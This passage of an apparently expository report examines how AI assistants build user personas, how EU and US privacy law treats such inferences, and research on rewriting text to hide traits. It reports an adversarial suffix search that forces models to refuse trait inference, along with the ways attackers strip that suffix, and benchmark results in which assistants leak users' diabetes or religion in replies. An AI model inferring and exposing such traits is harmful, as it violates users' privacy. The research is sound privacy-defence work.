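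Companies may profile people if they follow the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 22 sets a stricter rule for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing a shorter reply for Dana doesn't have such effects, but her persona could become part of a decision that does. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If an insurer relied that heavily on Dana's persona, the company that wrote it might come under Article 22, even though the insurer set the price.

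### Reusing chats for a new purpose

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not use them for an incompatible one. The regulation lists five things to consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. Here is how they might apply to two uses of Dana's chats:

| Factor | Style persona for her own replies | Health profile for choosing adverts |
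|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both help her write | Weak |
| Context, including her relationship with the company | She came to this assistant for help | She came for help, not for offers |
| Nature of the data | Preferences, though the chats include a sick note | Health |
| Possible consequences | A reply in the wrong style | Exposure, or offers that play on her worries |
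| Safeguards | The company can discard everything but style | Few would help, since the profile has to lead back to her |

This test resembles contextual integrity because it depends on context and relationships. A company can avoid it by getting Dana's consent to the new purpose, or by naming a very broad purpose from the start. Regulators have tried to limit broad purposes. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a specific purpose.

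The GDPR is more lenient with scientific research, which it presumes is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data if the researchers use proper safeguards. This presumption helps a project like RLHI, but a company would have more trouble relying on it to train a commercial assistant on its customers' chats.

### Choosing a legal ground

A company also needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds. For a persona, the realistic options are a contract with the user, the user's consent and the company's legitimate interests.

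In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU held that the contract ground covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The court doubted that personalised content on Facebook met this standard, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant can also answer questions without a profile of the user, so a company would struggle to justify profiling Dana under its contract with her unless she had signed up for an assistant that remembers her.

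Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Accepting a long agreement with one click is unlikely to meet those conditions for a persona that the company also uses for training.

Many AI companies therefore rely on legitimate interests, which don't require consent. The EDPB sets out a test with three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly described and real interest. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
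2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well.
3. The user's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

RLHI would face a serious challenge at the second step, because Kleine Buening and colleagues have a less intrusive method that doesn't link conversations. A company could answer that personas improved RLHI's results. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't show whether the less intrusive method works as well as RLHI.

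At the third step, the EDPB gives a lot of weight to what people reasonably expect. Mentioning a practice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself make people expect it. Regulators may also consider whether the processing changes only the user's own service or the product for everyone. Dana's reply persona should therefore pass this step more easily than a persona used in training.

The EDPB suggests safeguards that could help a company pass the balancing test, including an unconditional opt-out before processing starts. Another safeguard is to prevent anyone from combining data through individual identifiers, which would rule out linking a user's conversations. The EDPB accepts that this may be unsuitable if the company has shown a reasonable need to gather different data about one person. Persona inference can't work without linking conversations, so the company would have to show that need.

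### When a clue becomes sensitive data

The GDPR forbids processing special category data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A company's legitimate interests are not an exception, so it matters whether the ban covers traits that nobody stated. The CJEU has read the ban broadly in three judgments.

The earliest ruling is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuanian law required some people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such a name is processing of special category data, and its ruling covered facts that a reader could reach by "comparison or deduction". The law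 firm MHC points out that the court disagreed with its own adviser, the Advocate General.

In C-252/21, the court considered Meta's practice of linking Facebook accounts to visits to other websites and apps, some of which could reveal sensitive facts. It held that the ban applies even if the revealed information is incorrect, and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. So the ban still applies if the company wrongly infers from Dana's recipes that she is a Muslim.

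The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), concerned a German pharmacy that used Amazon to sell medicines that only pharmacies could sell but that didn't need a prescription. The CJEU held that customers' orders were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer. Dana's pharmacy costs are less specific than an order for a named medicine, but together with a sick note they suggest an illness in much the same way.

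The court went further in the Meta case, ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Long chat histories usually contain at least one sensitive item. On a strict reading, a company would need an exception before a model could read Dana's history, even if the model wrote down only that she likes short drafts.

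The most useful exception is explicit consent. Claude's setting for sensitive memories is off until the user turns it on, which is fairly close to a request for explicit consent. But Dana can't consent for her mother if the medicine is her mother's.

Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The CJEU requires that the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data public. WildChat's users had to click to accept publication, so they may well have met that standard for their chats, but the users of an ordinary assistant haven't.

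Critics of the strict reading can argue that it would make much of ordinary business unlawful, because surnames, grocery orders and holiday dates can all hint at religion. National courts have sometimes been more lenient. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it took a narrower view of the ban for sensitive data that Meta hadn't targeted. But that was an urgent procedure about public posts. The decision gives little support to a company that asks a model to infer health from private chats, because that company is targeting sensitive data.

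### When logs and models count as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim their logs are anonymous. Removing names isn't enough if somebody could still identify a user by means they are reasonably likely to use. Zaman and Garimella showed that redacted ChatGPT logs still reveal users' traits. Those traits make users easier to identify, which counts against a claim of anonymity, though the traits alone don't identify anyone.

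The same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), an EU banking agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The CJEU held that the comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify the writers. The agency could identify them, so it still had a duty to tell them who would receive their data. An assistant company that sends out personas under code numbers would likewise have to tell its users who receives their data, even if the recipient could not identify them.

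A trained model can also contain personal data. Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in its training set, or of getting such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. A European company that trained a model on personas, as in RLHI, would have to test whether the model could repeat any of them before calling it anonymous.

Regulators can fine a company that has trained a model unlawfully, order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. But if the company shows that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach shouldn't make it unlawful to run the model. The company could then keep the model, although a regulator could still punish the breach.

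### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information about an identifiable person would not always count. Member states rejected that change, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An early Council draft had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

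KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes several parts of the member states' version that would affect personas:

- **Legitimate interests:** Companies could expressly use this ground to develop and run AI. They would still have to weigh users' interests against their own.
- **Objections:** People could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever legal ground the company relied on.
- **Sensitive data:** Companies could train on sensitive data that ended up in their datasets incidentally. They would have to delete whatever they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.
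- **Coded data:** Data under a code would not be personal for a recipient that couldn't identify the person. They would become personal again if that recipient passed them to someone who could.

The rule on sensitive data could excuse a company for having Dana's sick note somewhere in a large training set. It doesn't seem to excuse a persona that describes her as ill, because the company would have produced that information on purpose.

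Critics see the package as a large concession to AI companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says it weakens data protection, and the campaign group noyb, in *AI*, calls it "digital expropriation". The effect on personas may be smaller than they suggest, because many companies already rely on legitimate interests and the balancing test would remain.

None of this was law by early December 2026. KIberblick expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions would have to negotiate. That date now looks optimistic, because *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused after a split in its largest group.

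### Does the AI Act add anything?

The EU's AI Act adds little for an ordinary persona. It bans some systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort people by religion, race or sexual orientation, and most systems that use such data to detect emotions at work or in schools. These bans don't cover a model that infers Dana's religion or mood from the content of her messages.

Other parts of the Act depend on what a company does with the profile. A company may not exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability or financial situation in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also treats systems for certain uses, including hiring, credit and health insurance, as high-risk. If such a system profiles people, it is high-risk even if the provider says its role is minor. High-risk systems carry stricter duties, which would apply to an employer that screened applicants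 using personas but not to the company that uses a persona to shorten Dana's emails. The EU has postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

### California's rules on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers larger businesses that handle Californians' data. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business produced them itself. A business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, so Dana could see what the business inferred about her, but not necessarily how.

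A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. The law therefore still covers a persona after it is moved from a database into a model.

The CCPA also gives people a right to limit how businesses use sensitive information, which includes health, religion and immigration status. A user can restrict a business to uses needed for a service "reasonably expected by an average consumer", plus a few others such as security. This right doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business handles without trying to infer anything about the person. So Dana can probably use it if the assistant builds a profile of her from her visa question, but she can't if the assistant only processes the question to answer it.

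California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. They will have to tell people about the system, explain how it reached a result and, in many cases, let them opt out. But the rules cover only significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare, and only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply to a persona that only shapes replies or adverts, though earlier drafts did cover behavioural advertising.

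California's law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, is mainly about safety. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is a machine if someone might otherwise think it was human, and have a plan for users who mention suicide. The law doesn't give users a right to see or delete what a chatbot infers about them. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies from selling users' messages and restricts using them to choose adverts, but it doesn't cover general assistants that people happen to use for support.

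### Federal law and changes to the terms

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include breaking a promise about data.

The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that changed their terms after collecting people's information. In 2004, it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' details, then rented them out and rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2023, it brought a similar case against the genetic testing company 1Health. In February 2024, it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on existing data could also be unfair or deceptive.

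The FTC can demand that a company delete models as well as pay a fine. It alleged that the photo app Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition, and in 2021 it made the company delete the models it had trained on their photos. If an assistant promised Dana not to build a profile from her chats and then built one anyway, the FTC could ask for a similar remedy.

This protects Dana only from broken promises and unfair surprises. If the company had told her clearly at the start that it would infer a persona, it would have broken no promise, and the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair for some other reason. She also can't bring a case under the FTC Act herself.

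### Why health privacy law doesn't usually help

HIPAA, a US federal law, protects medical information held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. It protects Dana's symptoms in her doctor's files but usually not in her chats. If she downloads her medical records and uploads them to a consumer assistant, HIPAA doesn't cover the assistant's copy.

But if her hospital provides the assistant, the company running it would normally be working for the hospital and so would have to follow HIPAA.

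Some states have tried to close this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it needs the information to provide a service the person has asked for. If an assistant inferred Dana's illness from her budget, the company that runs it would have trouble showing that the inference was necessary to add up her costs.

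### When a court wants the chats

Courts can override a company's promises and its users' choices. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

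The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were unrelated to the case. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026, and the court limited who could see the conversations and how they could be used.

The sample exposes many individual chats but few people's histories. If OpenAI drew it at random from 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. The sample would then have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one of Dana's five chats, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including two or more. For someone with 1,000 chats, the chance of two or more would be 26%, although the recipients would still have to work out that the same person wrote them.

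The order to keep logs was a greater threat to the privacy of people's histories, because the company could still connect the logs to accounts. Deleting a chat protects Dana only if the company is free to delete it. If the company never writes a persona, a court can't order it to keep one.

### What Dana could demand

Suppose Dana finds out that her assistant has a persona describing her as a Muslim software developer with a long-term illness. Her options would depend on where she lived:

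| What she wants | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| See the persona | Yes, including inferences | Yes, if the company used the inferences to build a profile |
| Correct a mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Delete her chats | Yes, if a ground for erasure applies | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Delete the persona | Yes, if a ground for erasure applies | Unclear |
| Stop its use for training | She can object or withdraw consent | No general right, but she can limit the use of sensitive information |
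| Stop its use for adverts | Yes, for direct marketing | Only some uses |

An EU access request could give Dana more information than the assistant's settings page. The company's answer can't leave out personal data just because they seem unimportant, as ChatGPT's memory summary can. She could also ask who had received the persona and how long the company would keep it. The GDPR's separate right to move data to another service covers only data she provided, so she could take her chats to a competitor but might have to copy the persona herself.

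A guess can be hard to correct when it is stated as a probability. If the persona says Dana "is a Muslim" and she isn't, it is plainly wrong, but the company could defend "probably has a long-term illness" as a fair estimate. The Article 29 Working Party discussed a similar case in its 2018 guidelines on profiling, in which a clinic's computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The Working Party said the label isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never develops the disease, but the patient can add a statement giving more information. Dana could add that the medicine was for her mother, but that would reveal something about her mother's health.

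In the EU, a user can have a company erase her profile if she withdraws the consent it was based on, if the company no longer needs it, or if the company made it unlawfully. She can also object to the company's use of the profile when its legal basis is legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If the profile is used for direct marketing, she can object without giving a reason, and the company must stop.

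California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer. The company produced Dana's persona rather than collecting it from her, so it could argue that it may keep the persona after deleting her chats. She would have a clearer right to deletion if the persona had reached a data broker, because a separate law lets Californians send a single request that reaches every registered broker, and the brokers must delete inferences too.

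California's rules on adverts have a similar gap. Dana can stop a business from selling her information or sharing it for adverts based on her activity across different companies' services. That right doesn't cover an assistant that uses its own chats with her to choose the adverts it displays, although she could still limit its use of information about her health or religion.

To use these rights, Dana also has to know that the persona exists. A company that uses personas only in training may never show her one, and after training it may be impossible to remove her influence from the model. KC and colleagues point out that a model doesn't store facts as separate records, which makes it hard to see, correct or delete one person's information.

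### Lawful uses that break users' norms

A company can get valid consent for something that most users would reject. Suppose the assistant asks Dana, on a separate screen and in plain words, whether it may send her persona to an insurer in return for a discount. She can refuse and keep using the assistant, but she accepts because money is tight. Her consent could well be valid in the EU. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with outsiders using inferences about them, and contextual integrity gives a reason to object that doesn't depend on Dana's choice. If healthy people accept the discount, insurers may assume that those who refuse are ill, so one person's consent can weaken everyone else's privacy.

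The law can also fail to cover a change of context because it limits data use by purpose. If a company's stated purpose is to personalise replies, that purpose may cover using Dana's illness both in a health chat and in an email to her manager. The company and the user are the same in both cases, yet the email breaks a norm that almost everyone would recognise. KC and colleagues accept that purpose limitation captures part of this problem, but argue that a legal purpose is not the same as a social context. A regulator could require narrower purposes, such as "personalising health answers". That would help, but the company would then have to sort mixed conversations by context.

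The law is sometimes stricter than people's norms. Several of Taheri and colleagues' disabled participants were glad that an assistant remembered what they needed, and nobody would expect a human helper to get explicit consent before remembering that someone uses a wheelchair. But under the GDPR, a company that stores the same fact is handling health data and will usually need explicit consent. This small burden seems reasonable because a company keeps far more records than a helper does and can use them in many more ways.

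The law comes closest to users' norms where it depends on what people reasonably expect, as in the EU's balancing test and California's right to limit sensitive uses. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would go further by requiring companies to justify each important conclusion, even one users had come to expect. Without such a right, a company can improve its legal position by making profiling familiar. After a few years of clear notices and routine use, a regulator could decide that Dana should have expected a persona, even if she still thought the company should not have written one.

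## Can conversations be edited so that they reveal less?

Editing a conversation before anyone profiles it can hide much about the writer, but not everything. In tests, the best rewriting methods roughly halved how often a language model correctly guessed the writer's traits, but the tests used collections of posts much shorter than a regular user's chat history.

### Why removing names isn't enough

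Ordinary redaction software masks names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, but leaves the topic, the style and the writer's circumstances intact. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the "left shark" was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

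Researchers tested redaction on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the users' traits correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure software had redacted them.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 144 human rights judgments. One program masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a model could still infer about two-thirds of the personal details.

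### Rewriting against a model that guesses

Staab and colleagues' own method uses one model to find the clues and another to remove them:

1. The first model guesses the writer's traits and explains which clues it used.
2. The second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The first model guesses again from the new text alone. The process stops when it can no longer infer the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

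GPT-4's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. GPT-4 hid more in two rounds with the guesses than in five rounds without them.

Specific facts were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. It could still guess some traits from the topic, too. If someone writes about which shade of lipstick to wear, a model may guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct reference to her sex is removed.

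Rewriting removed some of the text's meaning. Human judges scored how well the text kept its original meaning, from 0 to 1. Rewritten text scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three, while text masked by Azure scored 0.47. The judges considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones.

GPT-4 was a strong attacker in 2024, but newer models can probably find clues that it missed. Staab and colleagues found that better models also rewrite text better, but that doesn't help with a message already in a company's log.

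The method also did worse on longer documents. Oh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the texts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess personal details from the rewritten versions. The rewriting protected 79.5% of the main person's details in online posts averaging 260 characters, but only 45.0% in court judgments averaging 3,918. Length may not be the only reason, since judgments describe people in much more detail. On the judgments, simply telling GPT-4.1 to black out personal details protected more (63.8%) but left a less useful text.

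Rewriting to protect one person can also leave others exposed. Rewriting the judgments this way protected only 35.9% of the details about all the people mentioned in them. If Dana edits a chat to hide her own illness, the chat may still reveal her mother's.

Later work builds on the same idea. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite, guess and judge the result. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) adapts the method to run locally, so users don't have to send their original text to another company's online rewriting service.

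### Making the model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences. The first, TRACE, is a more detailed version of Staab and colleagues' method that also gives the rewriter a list of the words that seem to contribute most to the guess and a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

The second, RPS, leaves the message as it is and adds a string to the end, meant to make a model refuse when someone asks it to infer the writer's traits. To find such a string, a program starts with a handwritten one and randomly replaces parts of it, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that probability reaches 80%, the program looks for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize".

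Together, the two defences cut the accuracy of several small open models from around 50% to below 5%. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time.

The string works less well against an attacker who expects it:

| Traits guessed correctly (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7 | 57.1 |
| With the added string | 1.7 | 0 |
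| Attacker cuts off the last few characters | 27.4 | 0.8 |
| Attacker has GPT-4o remove odd-looking text first | 23.6 | 33.9 |

The program needs the model's word probabilities to find the string, so the researchers used only TRACE against closed models. On one dataset, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27%, but Staab and colleagues' method did slightly better (26%) when GPT-4o did the rewriting. TRACE was clearly better on a second dataset, where it reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 42% for the older method. A model scored TRACE 87 out of 100 for usefulness and the older method 88.

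The added string might protect public posts from strangers, but it is a poor defence against the company that runs the chatbot. That company receives Dana's messages and chooses the model that profiles her, so it can remove the string or switch models. Yan and colleagues measured usefulness by how similar the edited text was to the original, which doesn't show whether an assistant would still help with the request.

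Some models answer even when given a string meant to make them refuse. For these, the researchers look for a string that produces a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. If this worked on Dana's assistant, it would hide her sex only by giving her a false persona.

### Keeping what the request needs

Sometimes a message has to include a personal detail, as when a user wants advice about diabetes. IntentAnony, the system presented in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), therefore first infers the writer's purpose, such as sharing information or asking for help. It then lists the clues to each personal trait and limits how much the text may reveal about that trait, given that purpose. Finally, a model keeps the clues that the purpose requires, in vaguer form if necessary, and removes or weakens the rest.

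The researchers merged each author's comments and tested IntentAnony on 458 real and 205 invented authors. Correct guesses fell from 65.0% to 35.3% for the real authors and from 60.7% to 41.0% for the invented ones. Staab and colleagues' method reached 36.5% and 33.4% in the same tests, so IntentAnony didn't protect privacy better overall. It did score higher on usefulness, with 0.92 out of 1 on both datasets, compared with 0.79 and 0.72 for Staab and colleagues' method.

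Editing did nothing to hide the real authors' incomes, which the attacker guessed correctly 73.6% of the time before and 74.5% after. DeepSeek-V3.2 did all the rewriting, guessing and judging in the main test, so a different attacker might find clues that it missed. The researchers had also removed texts whose purpose was unclear, which probably made the task easier.

Dash and colleagues built a tool alongside their study of ChatGPT's memory, called Attribution Shield, that applies a similar idea to chatbot requests. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if that seems sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

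The researchers report that over 94% of the reworded requests prevented attribution to the user, but their test supports a weaker claim. They showed GPT-4o about 36 pairs of requests and asked which one in each pair revealed less about the user's own actions. GPT-4o chose the reworded request 94.4% of the time for one version of the tool and every time for another. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could still infer something about the user from the new wording. For example, someone who asks how to quit cannabis probably uses it or knows someone who does. Two of the researchers judged that 87% to 91% of the reworded requests still got a useful reply.

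### Editing Dana's sick note

Dana's request for a sick note shows what these methods can and can't save her from:

| Version | Message | What it still suggests | What Dana has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Write a polite note to my manager, Helen, asking for Thursday off. I'm sick again and I feel bad for the parcel-tracking team." | A recurring illness, her line of work and her manager's name | Nothing |
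| Names and dates masked | "Write a polite note to my manager, [NAME], asking for [DAY] off. I'm sick again and I feel bad for the parcel-tracking team." | A recurring illness and her line of work | Fill in two blanks |
| Only what the note needs | "Write a polite note asking my manager for a day off sick." | Someone with a job is ill | Add the details and the apology |
| No mention of illness | "Write a polite note asking a manager for a day off." | Someone probably has a job | Add the reason too |

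The third version seems the best compromise. It leaves out the word "again", which was the main sign of a lasting illness, and Dana can add the missing details in less than a minute.

### Fifty harmless messages

Even the third version could help to reveal a long-term illness if Dana sent something like it every month. Suppose, as before, that the odds of her having one start at 1 to 20, and that each edited chat multiplies them by only 1.1. One chat raises the probability from 4.8% to 5.2%, which any test would count as safe. Fifty independent clues of that size multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and raise the probability to 85%. If only 20 of the chats contained such a clue, the figure would be 25%. (These numbers are invented, and real clues would overlap.)

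A tool that checks one message at a time can't detect this and would also miss scattered clues like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Zaman and Garimella's filtered histories still revealed most users' countries.

Researchers need to test protection by giving the attacker everything a user has sent and checking how its guesses improve as the history grows. Existing tests do this only in part. Staab and colleagues limited each user's comments to about 700 words, and Dash and colleagues chose requests that they could test without replaying the earlier conversation.

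An editing tool could also read Dana's earlier chats and warn her when a new message, combined with them, would reveal traits she wants to hide. But the tool would have to keep her history and look for those traits itself, so she would need to trust it more than she trusts the assistant.

### When the assistant writes the message

Editing what Dana types doesn't protect her if the assistant reveals private details when it writes to others for her. Huang, Fu and colleagues tested for this in *InferPriv* (October 2026). They gave assistants memories about invented users, then had the assistants answer routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. Each memory included three records pointing to a sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. Another model read only the reply and had up to three guesses at the user's private traits.

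The results below cover tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. The researchers subtracted guesses that were right even when the memory contained no such records.

| Assistant | Named the trait, with a privacy instruction | Trait could be inferred, with the instruction | Trait could be inferred, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
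| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

When instructed not to overshare sensitive information, three of the five models almost never named the trait, but they still revealed it through helpful requests. One reply asked a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes. Others asked for meals with less salt or travel that ended before sundown on Friday.

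These rates are higher than the risk from a single email because the researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait. The researchers also counted every correct inference as a privacy violation, although some users would willingly reveal their diabetes to get a fridge.

When the researchers redacted the trait's name from the memory but left the surrounding details, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate stayed at about 25%. They suggest the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, or get the user's approval before sending a revealing message. A second model could also check each reply and remove clues that the task doesn't need, as Staab and colleagues' method does for text that people write themselves.

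### Who has to do the editing?

Yan and colleagues point out that developers can't remove a model's ability to infer traits without making it less useful, so protection often falls to users, who aren't very good at it. Wang and colleagues tested whether people could spot what a text revealed, then told them what it was and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given a simple prompt. Rescriber, a redaction tool, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words, counting only texts in which it found something to change.

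Participants mostly reworded the text without removing the clue. In the example that revealed someone was a taxi driver, one participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving. Replacing a detail with something more general worked much more often than rewording, as when one participant changed "MBA" to "my degree".

In real use, nobody tells Dana which trait to hide. Warning panels like the one Nezhad and colleagues tested can help, but *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) acknowledges that users have to keep judging what is appropriate to reveal.

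Automatic rewriting reduces the work of editing. In *Protecting Users From Themselves*, Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) place a small model between the user and the chatbot to rewrite details that the request doesn't need. About 76% of the people who evaluated the new requests preferred them to the originals. But someone still has to install the tool and check that it hasn't changed the meaning, which is harder for people who type slowly or aren't fluent in the language.

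The company is better placed to do this because it knows what its models infer and can change the default for everyone. Local editing is still useful for people who don't trust the company, since it is the only one of these protections that works before the company receives the message.

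## Can a system personalise with a smaller or better protected profile?

A system can personalise with a smaller profile, and in some tests models did better with one because irrelevant memories misled them. Those memories also expose more about the user. But each protection covers only one stage, such as writing the persona or training on it, so a company would have to combine several.

### Inferring less

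The simplest measure is to record less about the user. RLHI prompts the model only for response preferences, and a persona such as "likes official terms explained in plain words" would be of little use to anyone who stole it. But the model still has to read Dana's chats to write that persona.

An assistant can apply even a harmless preference in the wrong context. *BenchPreS* tests whether models hold back stored preferences that don't suit a message to someone else. Models that followed preferences more closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong. For example, an assistant that has stored Dana's preference for plain language might explain official terms to the immigration officer handling Dana's visa.

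A company can also ban sensitive traits from memory, as Claude does by default. Yang and colleagues showed the limit of such bans, since no single session in their test cases revealed the secret. Their results also suggest what a thinner memory can achieve:

| Memory system | All parts of the secret reached the model | Secret revealed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% of trials | 13.9% of cases | 20.1% |
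| LangMem | 60.2% of trials | 5.9% of cases | 13.5% |
| No history | Never | Never | 12.8% |

When all the parts reached the model, it stated the secret in about 14% of its answers with either system. LangMem therefore seems to have protected people mainly by losing information, and it was also somewhat less useful.

A ban also has to cover people other than the user. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios in which sharing one person's information would expose someone else. Seven scored below 74% at identifying who else the information concerned. Six scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

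Asking the user is the most direct way to avoid unwelcome inferences. The assistant could ask Dana whether she always wants short drafts and save only her answer. She would then know what the persona contains and could refuse, as some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants might have done. There seems to be little evidence on how many questions people will tolerate. One answer may not fit every situation either, because Dana might want short emails to her manager but long explanations of visa rules.

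### Dividing memory by context

A system can store a fact and still limit where the assistant uses it. For example, it could keep Dana's health chats separate from her work chats and give the model only the group that is relevant to her current request.

In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much models gain from having only the relevant history. They created 756 histories of invented users, each with eight past sessions and a new request. The users' preferences depended on the situation. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr Chen, but welcomes computational methods when working with Dr Park. The users only hinted at these preferences in their feedback, and the model had to work out which one applied to the new request.

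| Model | F1 with all eight sessions | F1 with only the relevant sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 |

All ten models improved, by roughly 20 to 30 points. Their replies also suited the user better, and GPT-4o's average score rose from 6.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Limiting memory by context therefore doesn't have to make an assistant less useful. In this test, the other sessions were mostly a distraction. The researchers read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% had taken a preference from the wrong context.

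However, the researchers picked the relevant sessions for the model and left out sessions in which the user had held the opposite preference in the same context and later changed their mind. A real system that divided memory by context would keep those older sessions, so it would probably gain less. It would also need fairly narrow contexts, since a general "work" folder would put Dr Chen and Dr Park together.

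### What happens when a model sees everything

Many assistants put all of a user's memories before the new request and rely on the model to use them sensibly. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works.

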